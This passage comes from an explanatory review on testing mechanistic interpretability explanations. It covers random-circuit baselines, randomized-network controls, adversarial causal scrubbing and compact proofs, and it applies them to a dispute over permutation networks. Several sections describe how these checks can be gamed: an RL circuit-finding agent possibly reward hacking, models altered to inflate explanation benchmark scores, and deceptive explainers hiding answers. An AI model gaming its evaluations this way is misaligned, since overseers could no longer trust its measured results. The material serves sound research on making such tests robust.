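A faithfulness score is hard to judge without a baseline. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones, built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. A circuit passes if there is significant evidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. At the usual 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

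The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. The Docstring and induction circuits, both from much smaller models, passed against random circuits with 30%. But removing about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections, or about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness. A circuit can therefore beat nearly all random circuits even if many of its connections do nothing for the task.

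The comparison is also easy to game by selection. If someone draws 100 random circuits and submits the most faithful one, it has about a 97% chance of beating at least 96 of 100 new random circuits, even though only luck distinguishes it. Shi and colleagues warn that practitioners could misuse their tests through p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result.

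They also designed three stricter tests:

- The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- The independence test checks whether the rest of the model, without the circuit, has scores unrelated to the intact model's.
- The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing a random, presumably useless, connection added to the circuit.

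Two circuits compiled from known algorithms passed the equivalence, independence and minimality tests. None of the four circuits found in trained models passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 10% or fewer. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests. The main results also list the Docstring circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the random ones.

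In all three tests, a circuit passes unless the data show that it fails, so weak data make passing easier. With the tolerance the researchers used, a circuit tested on only six prompts would pass the equivalence test even if it did worse than the model on all six (p = 0.0508). The equivalence test also counts only which of the two does better on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit that does far better on half of the prompts and far worse on the other half therefore passes, as in the cancellation examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit.

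An ablation that does more damage doesn't always remove more of the mechanism. The same study found that under resampling ablation, removing all of the model's connections did less harm than removing only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

### Controls on randomized networks

Testers can make a comparison with chance robust to selection by repeating the whole search on networks that don't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such controls. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which experimenters put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

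In the proposed test, a researcher applies a method to the trained network and gets an explanation with score T. The researcher then randomizes the network's weights B times and applies the same method to each randomized network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the method searches through thousands of circuits, the same search runs on every randomized network and raises their scores too, so the comparison accounts for the selection. This works only if the researcher repeats every step on each randomized network, including any adjustments made by hand.

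The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* use probes, which are small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Probes could read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT much better than chance, but no layer was significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomized copies. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were better than the randomized copies, because much of the information is already available from the words. In a similar test on the locations of places, coordinates were significantly easier to read from the final layers of a trained network than from copies with randomized layers.

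This evidence is about probes, so it doesn't show how many published circuits would fail. The control also can't distinguish between two explanations that both depend on real structure in the trained network. An appendix illustrates this limit with the OR network. Under ordinary faithfulness, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all get a perfect score. Preferring smaller circuits leaves {A} and {B}, which are interchangeable, so no impartial simplicity criterion can separate them. If the tester also forces single components to chosen values, only {A, B} still matches the network. For example, with an input of 0, forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1, while the circuit {B} still predicts 0.

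The appendix also proves that adding interventions cannot increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But a researcher can still choose the interventions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error so that a favored explanation scores best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and asks only that researchers report their choices. It also notes that in larger networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways.

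### A learning agent that optimizes the score

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning to find circuits in GPT-2 small, so the agent was rewarded directly for a high score. It starts with 3,000 candidate connections, already selected by one of the older search methods, and removes some at each step. Its faithfulness score is

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the divergence between the intact model and the circuit, and KL_cut is the divergence after removing every connection. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if f falls below a target.

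An agent might find circuits that exploit the reward, so Khadka added three checks that the reward doesn't include. Removing the circuit from the model should destroy the behavior, a random circuit of the same size should be unfaithful, and the circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers identified by hand. On seven behaviors that the agent had not trained on, f fell to between −0.05 and 0.04 when Khadka removed the circuit, and it was 0.00 for the random circuits. For the six behaviors with known components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 known components.

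These results are some evidence against reward hacking, but an oversized circuit can easily pass the checks. On one simple logic task, the agent's circuit passed all three checks and contained all five known components, but it had 1,175 connections and an f of 0.83. ACDC found a more faithful circuit for the same task, with 108 connections and an f of 0.93. A large circuit is also more likely to contain any given component by chance, so recovery rates would be more informative alongside the rates for random circuits drawn from the same 3,000 candidates.

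The agent also wasn't a determined adversary. Its candidates were connections that already seemed important, and it had no incentive to leave out a necessary one. Khadka measured faithfulness on 20 pairs of prompts per behavior, and a failure that affects 5% of prompts has a 36% chance of not appearing in a sample that size. If the agent could find circuits that fail only on rare prompts, this score would barely penalize them.

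### Changing the network instead of the explanation

Someone who controls the network can also change how it reacts to the test without changing the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for explanations that highlight the most important words in a text. One common score measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and another measures how much confidence remains when only those words are kept. These scores correspond to tests of whether a network's components are necessary and sufficient for a behavior, respectively.

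A model can learn to treat texts with missing words differently from normal texts. Suppose removing the words an explanation highlights lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 60%. If someone changes the model so that its confidence drops to 10% on such texts, the fall grows from 30 points to 80, while its behavior on normal texts stays the same. Hsia and colleagues greatly raised both scores this way, without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They also inflated a different set of scores, designed to prevent such exploits, by choosing highlighted words that encode the answer.

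Zero ablation, like removing words from an input, can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so a developer could probably train the network to fail in that state. Resampled activations would be harder to detect individually, but a combination of activations from different inputs might still reveal the test.

### The statistics side by side

In this table, E marks entries based on an experiment, including experiments on small hand-built networks, and A marks entries based on an argument or a worked example.

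| Statistic | What it catches | How it can still be gamed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between average losses | Changes in average performance (E) | Let improvements and damage cancel (E) | One set of runs (A) |
| Average absolute difference in loss per run | Cancellation between inputs (A) | Swap one wrong answer for another, or split up the noise (A) | The same runs, but it penalizes harmless noise (A) |
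| Divergence between intact and intervened outputs | Any change in the outputs (A) | Split up the noise or hide errors within the tolerance (A); add unneeded connections (E) | The same runs, but it penalizes harmless noise (A) |
| Worst input or high percentile | Rare failures (E) | Leave the difficult inputs out of the dataset (A) | About 1,000 samples for the 99th percentile and 31,000 for the 99.9th, at the confidence levels above (A) |
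| Worst subset of components | Redundant parts missing from the circuit (E) | Try only a few subsets (E); include the whole network (A) | Number of subsets doubles with each component (A) |
| Rank against random circuits | Circuits no better than chance (A) | Submit the best of many circuits (A); keep unneeded connections (E) | About 100 extra circuits (E) |
| Rank against randomized networks | Findings that don't depend on training (E, for probes only) | Misdescribe a structure that really exists (A) | At least 19 repeats of the whole search for p = 0.05 (A) |
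| Removing the circuit, and a random circuit of equal size | Circuits that the behavior doesn't depend on (A) | Add unneeded connections (E) | Two extra evaluations per circuit (A) |

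## Letting an opponent choose the test, and asking for proofs instead

A researcher who chooses both the hypothesis and the interventions may, intentionally or not, choose interventions that the hypothesis passes. One remedy is to have someone who wants the hypothesis to fail choose the interventions. Another is to ask what the explanation lets a researcher prove about the network, instead of testing it with interventions.

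### A contest between two players

The explainer proposes a hypothesis in the format of causal scrubbing. The hypothesis permits certain swaps and implies that they will preserve the network's average performance. The opponent then tries to add a detail that changes the scrubbed performance. Adding such a detail means treating something the explainer ignored as important, which rules out some of the swaps. Redwood Research thought this contest would probably fix the known cases in which causal scrubbing accepts a false hypothesis, because the opponent can point to an important mechanism that the explainer left out.

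An honest explainer wins if every permitted swap is harmless, since any selection of those swaps is then harmless too. The opponent can't beat such an explainer by adding a false detail, because a false detail, like a true one, only forbids swaps, and the explainer has already declared the remaining ones harmless. A deceptive explainer wins only if the opponent misses every selection of swaps that would expose the flaw, which is harder than passing ordinary causal scrubbing, where a single average has to come out right.

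One of the developers of causal scrubbing later remarked that the original argument for the method didn't justify making every permitted swap rather than only some of them. If a hypothesis is true, the result shouldn't change in either case.

### Joining two hypotheses

Chan and colleagues describe the opponent's move as a join of two hypotheses, which permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. To build it, a researcher gives the two interpretation graphs the same shape and labels each node with a pair of values, one from each hypothesis. Two inputs are then interchangeable at a node only if they produce the same pair of values there.

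In the earlier XOR example, the network should output whether two bits differ but instead outputs the first bit, and the explainer claims that it outputs the second. That claim permits swapping 00 with 10, which worsens performance, and 01 with 11, which improves it by the same amount. The opponent adds a detail that distinguishes 01 from 11 but not 00 from 10, so the join forbids the helpful swap and still permits the harmful one.

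| Input | Intact error | Average error under the explainer's hypothesis | Average error under the join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The average has moved from 0.5 to 0.75, so the opponent wins.

### The worst join and the worst swap

Joins don't catch every false hypothesis. Another of the earlier networks adds three digits and a last number, which is 1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number. If the last number is ℓ and scrubbing replaces it with ℓ′, the error is 2 + ℓ′ − ℓ. Whatever detail the opponent adds, scrubbing still draws each replacement from the same group as the original, so ℓ′ and ℓ have the same average within each group. The average error therefore stays at 2, and no join can expose the hypothesis.

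A commenter in the online discussion of these examples suggested a more aggressive move, replacing every member of a group with the same value. If the opponent always sets the last number to 1, the error is 2 when that number was already 1 and 4 when it was −1. The average error rises to 3, and the hypothesis fails. An even more aggressive opponent could choose the worst permitted swap separately for each input.

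These moves also affect reasonable hypotheses. The network that squares a sum produces an interference term, which counts as noise under the reasonable hypothesis. The table compares the average loss under each move for all three networks, using each network's original measure of error.

| Opponent's move | XOR, false hypothesis | Sum that is 2 too high, false hypothesis | Interference, reasonable hypothesis |
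| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No swaps | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Full set of swaps | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst join | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| One replacement for each group | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Worst swap for each input | 1 | 3 | 4 |

An ideal test would change the results for the two false hypotheses but not for the reasonable one. The worst-join test does not reject the reasonable hypothesis, but it also fails to reject one of the false ones. Choosing the worst swap for each input rejects both false hypotheses, but it also quadruples the loss under the reasonable one, because the opponent can give every input the largest interference value. A tester has to decide in advance whether "noise" means something harmless on average or harmless at every value.

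### How many of the known failures this repairs

Chan and colleagues say that adding details solves all of their counterexamples. This is true of the ones that leave out a correlation. Adding the inhibitory head exposes what the induction hypothesis left out. Splitting the interference term in two hid the false hypothesis's omission of x2², and requiring both halves to come from the same input exposes it.

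In the guessing game about hashes, the explainer hid the correct answers to the hard questions in the explanation, which raised the scrubbed score from 0.25 to 2.625. An opponent can add that the mode matters, so that hard questions swap only with other hard questions. The network then outputs "I don't know" for all of them, and the score returns to 0.25.

The subtler version, in which the explainer claimed that the network gets 41 out of 60 hard questions right, is harder to beat. That claim made the scrubbed score exactly 0.25, and adding the mode leaves it at 0.25. No detail unrelated to the correct answers will help, because under this hypothesis a guess is worth 0.5 on average whether it ends up on an easy question or a hard one, and swapping doesn't change the number of guesses.

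An opponent who knows the answers can do better. Suppose the detail separates out the hard questions whose claimed answer is wrong. For each possible claimed answer, that leaves 60 easy questions in a group with 41 hard ones. A hard question in that group receives a guess with probability 60/101, and the guess is always right and scores 10. The average score over all questions rises to about 2.2, so the opponent wins, but only by using the same information that the explainer used to cheat.

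An opponent can refute some other false hypotheses only by adding new inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal on every input in the dataset, and the hypothesis is that component a carries x2 when it really carries x1. The opponent cannot find a harmful swap that this hypothesis allows. The same is true if the hypothesis is that a graph compares x0 with x1 when it really compares their reciprocals.

### Why an opponent may lose to a false explanation

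Chan and colleagues guess, without proof, that rejecting every false explanation is an NP-hard problem, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. A small example shows where the difficulty could come from. Suppose a network has 40 components that output 0 or 1, and the hypothesis is that all 40 are unimportant, so the test can swap each one separately. If one input sets every component to 0 and another sets them all to 1, swaps between these two inputs can produce 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. Someone could build the network so that its output changes only when the 40 values satisfy a complicated logical formula. Finding values that satisfy a formula is a standard NP-hard problem, and if the formula had only one solution, random swaps would almost certainly miss it.

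Once the opponent has found the combination, a judge can confirm it with a single run of the network. The difficult work of finding it therefore falls to the opponent, who has a reason to do it. But if the opponent finds nothing, the judge can't tell whether the hypothesis is true or the opponent is too weak to refute it. This uncertainty matters most when the explainer is a search program that has optimized the hypothesis and the opponent is a person with only a few hours to spend.

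Both players are also allowed to rewrite the network's computation as long as the outputs stay the same, so they may describe it in ways that nobody knows how to combine. An explainer might write 2x₁x₂ as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂, while the opponent writes it as (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂². The opponent's first term has no counterpart in the explainer's version, so there is no obvious way to combine them. Requiring the opponent to use the explainer's graph would be simple, but it would let the explainer choose a graph in which the flaw can't appear. Chan and colleagues credit most of these ideas to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of such explanations, and report that it had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

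An honest explainer can also lose in this format, because anything a hypothesis doesn't mention counts as unimportant, so there is no way to offer a partial explanation. Suppose an explanation leaves out twenty minor components whose effects add up. Ten each raise the loss by 1%, and the other ten each lower it by 1%. Scrubbing all twenty has no net effect, but an opponent who adds the ten harmful ones back to the hypothesis raises the predicted loss by 10%. If the tolerance is 5%, the explainer loses, even though everything the explanation says about the main mechanism is correct.

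Chan and colleagues proposed the contest but did not report trying it. It is still unknown how often a real opponent would catch a false explanation or defeat a useful one.

### Explanations as a way to shorten a proof

In the contest, an explanation is accepted until someone refutes it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead credit an explanation only for what it helps to prove. They try to prove a lower bound on accuracy, for example that the network answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly.

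The proof relies on a program called a verifier, V, which reads the network's weights and the explanation and outputs a number. Before anyone runs it, the researchers prove that

V(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

for every possible network and every possible explanation, including false ones. The full proof consists of this general argument and a record of the program's run on the network in question. Its length is roughly the amount of computation in that run.

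Two verifiers need no explanation. One always outputs 0 as a lower bound on accuracy, which is true of every network and therefore uninformative. The other runs the network on every input and reports the exact accuracy, which takes far too long for a realistic number of inputs. A good explanation should let a verifier prove a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

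The verifier assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it amounts to setting the unexplained parts to whatever values hurt performance most. The verifier only has to calculate a limit on how much those values could reduce performance, whereas an opponent in the contest has to find them.

Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 3 points ahead of every other answer, and two unexplained parts can each reduce that lead by up to 2. The verifier has to allow for a reduction of 4, so it can't certify the answer. If the researchers discover that the two parts never reduce the lead on the same input, this better explanation lowers the bound on the total reduction to 2, and the verifier can certify the answer.

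### The price in computation and slack

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each transformer has a single attention head, which, according to the explanation, attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

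The researchers wrote 102 verifiers that use different amounts of this explanation. The table shows some of them, with each one's average bound across the 151 networks.

| Verifier | Proven accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | 70.2% | 2 million |
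| The same, with a cruder way of adding two bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Approximates the path that bypasses attention | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The second verifier does about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Its shortcut follows from the network's structure. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences made from a sequence's own numbers, it is also right on that sequence. The verifiers that do even less work lose much more.

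Much of the loss comes from how a verifier adds up worst cases. Suppose one quantity equals y, another equals −y, and y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0. A verifier that minimizes each quantity separately gets 0 and −10, so its lower bound on the sum is −10, because it used y = 0 for the first quantity and y = 10 for the second. If the verifier first moves the second quantity's y term into the first, the terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0. This kind of correction accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

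A low bound can therefore result from a clumsy proof as well as a bad explanation. But the bounds tended to be higher for networks that the explanation fitted better. In one group of verifiers, the extent to which the head's attention depended only on the size of the numbers accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds between networks.

The slack also grows as errors pass through successive steps. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the actual error in the matrices' product was small, but the worst-case limit on it was orders of magnitude larger, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, even a correct explanation of a deep network may prove very little. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases,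 but this would make a false pass possible again.

### A dispute about multiplying permutations

Researchers have used compact proofs in a disagreement about how small neural networks combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, and there are 120. The network receives two permutations and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible pairs of permutations, so everyone agrees on what the trained networks output.

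In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Each permutation x can be assigned a matrix ρ(x) so that multiplying two matrices matches combining their permutations. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). With the simplest such matrices, the trace counts the objects that end up where they started. If c is correct, undoing it after a and b puts all five objects back, so the trace is as high as possible.

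The proposal rested on four lines of evidence. The network's scores correlated with the trace, the weights appeared to store the matrices, the hidden layer appeared to compute their product, and ablations indicated that these parts accounted for most of the performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and concluded that it works by elimination. Suppose a neuron checks whether object 5 ends up in position 1. The first permutation moves object 5 to some position, and the second moves whichever object is in a certain position to position 1. Object 5 ends up in position 1 only if those two positions are the same.

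The neuron assigns the five positions the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number for the position where the first permutation puts object 5 and subtracts the number for the position whose object the second moves to position 1. If the positions match, the result is 0 and the neuron stays off. If the result is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that puts object 5 in position 1. The network sets negative results to 0, but a partner neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. Across the 25 combinations of object and position, the network can rule out every answer except the right one. The sets of permutations that a neuron treats alike are called cosets, which gives the account its name.

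### What the interventions showed

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account on 128 networks. They first removed the neurons whose values didn't cluster by coset, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of them. They then changed the networks in ways for which the account made a prediction:

| Intervention | Why the coset account expects the result | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | The two inputs carry different information | 1% |
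| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | Matching numbers no longer cancel | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | Matching numbers still cancel | 100% |
| Keep the size of negative results instead of setting them to 0 | Each neuron can detect every mismatch | 100%, with a lower loss |
| Add noise that averages 1 | Matching inputs no longer give 0 | 88% |

Every result fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues considered the fourth result especially strong evidence because the matrix account doesn't predict that the loss would fall. They also found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, apart from the trivial case of single numbers, and argued that most of the remaining evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well.

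But the interventions were a weaker test of the rival matrix account than they seem. On that account, the hidden layer multiplies matrices, but the account doesn't specify how the neurons do this. It therefore makes no definite prediction about the effect of changing how the neurons treat negative numbers. A result that only the other account predicts favors that account, but doesn't refute the matrix account.

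Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a more serious problem. They repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and the results went in the same direction. The tests had therefore produced a false acceptance, or something close to one, even though both sides were acting in good faith.

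### A third account, and what the proofs added

Wu and colleagues also looked for structure that both sides had missed. They found that the matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. A typical set for five objects consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation moves every vector in the set onto a vector in the set. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, b and b′. Together, the neurons give candidate answer z for inputs x and y the score

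f(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′))

The sum runs over all the pairs, a is a fixed vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to 0. The permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer.

The five-vector case shows why the right answer scores highest. If the vectors have length 1, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/4 with any other. Let T be the sum of all the ReLU terms. For the right answer, ρ changes nothing. Pairs with b = b′ contribute nothing because their ReLU term is 0, and all other pairs have a dot product of −1/4, so the score is T/4. For a wrong answer, ρ moves some b′ onto a different vector b, which makes the dot product for that pair 1. If the ReLU terms of such pairs add up to W, the score is −W + (T − W)/4 = T/4 − 5W/4. This is lower than T/4 whenever W is positive, which is the case if a gives different dot products with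 the vectors that ρ moves.

Both accounts were right about individual neurons. The neurons' weights come from the entries of a matrix representation, and they are also constant on cosets because many permutations leave a given vector unchanged. Ablation couldn't settle the dispute because both sides were pointing to the same neurons. Neither account showed how the neurons work together. The matrix account didn't explain the hidden layer's calculation, and the coset account would also fit many sets of weights that give wrong answers.

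The third account also explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The more common one needs a set of five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a verifier, which builds an idealized network that follows the account exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead. The verifier then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones, and counts the questions where the lead exceeds this limit. Under the vector account, the idealized network treats all 14,400 questions alike, so checking one of them is enough.

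| Verifier | Average proven accuracy over 100 networks | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs every question | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported here |
| Vector account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The vector account's 50.4% average combines bounds close to 100% for about half of the networks with bounds of 0% for the other half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 didn't fit the account, because either the vector a varied between pairs or some pairs were missing. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs were therefore a correct sign that the researchers didn't yet understand some of the networks, even though all 100 had the properties that the two earlier accounts describe.

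Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from either account, so the proofs didn't decide between them. They don't treat the coset account's 0% bound as a refutation, because they may have assumed a worse case than necessary when translating the informal explanation into a verifier. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a poor bound as weak evidence against it. The reverse was true of the interventions in this dispute, where a failed prediction would have been strong evidence against the coset account but the successful ones were only weak evidence for it.

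A deceptive explainer can't make a sound verifier overstate a network's accuracy, but the proof is about accuracy, not the mechanism. The verifier that runs the network on every question gives a perfect bound whatever explanation comes with it. Adding a false claim to the vector account wouldn't change the bound either, if the verifier never used that claim. A tight bound therefore supports only the claims that the verifier used to save computation.
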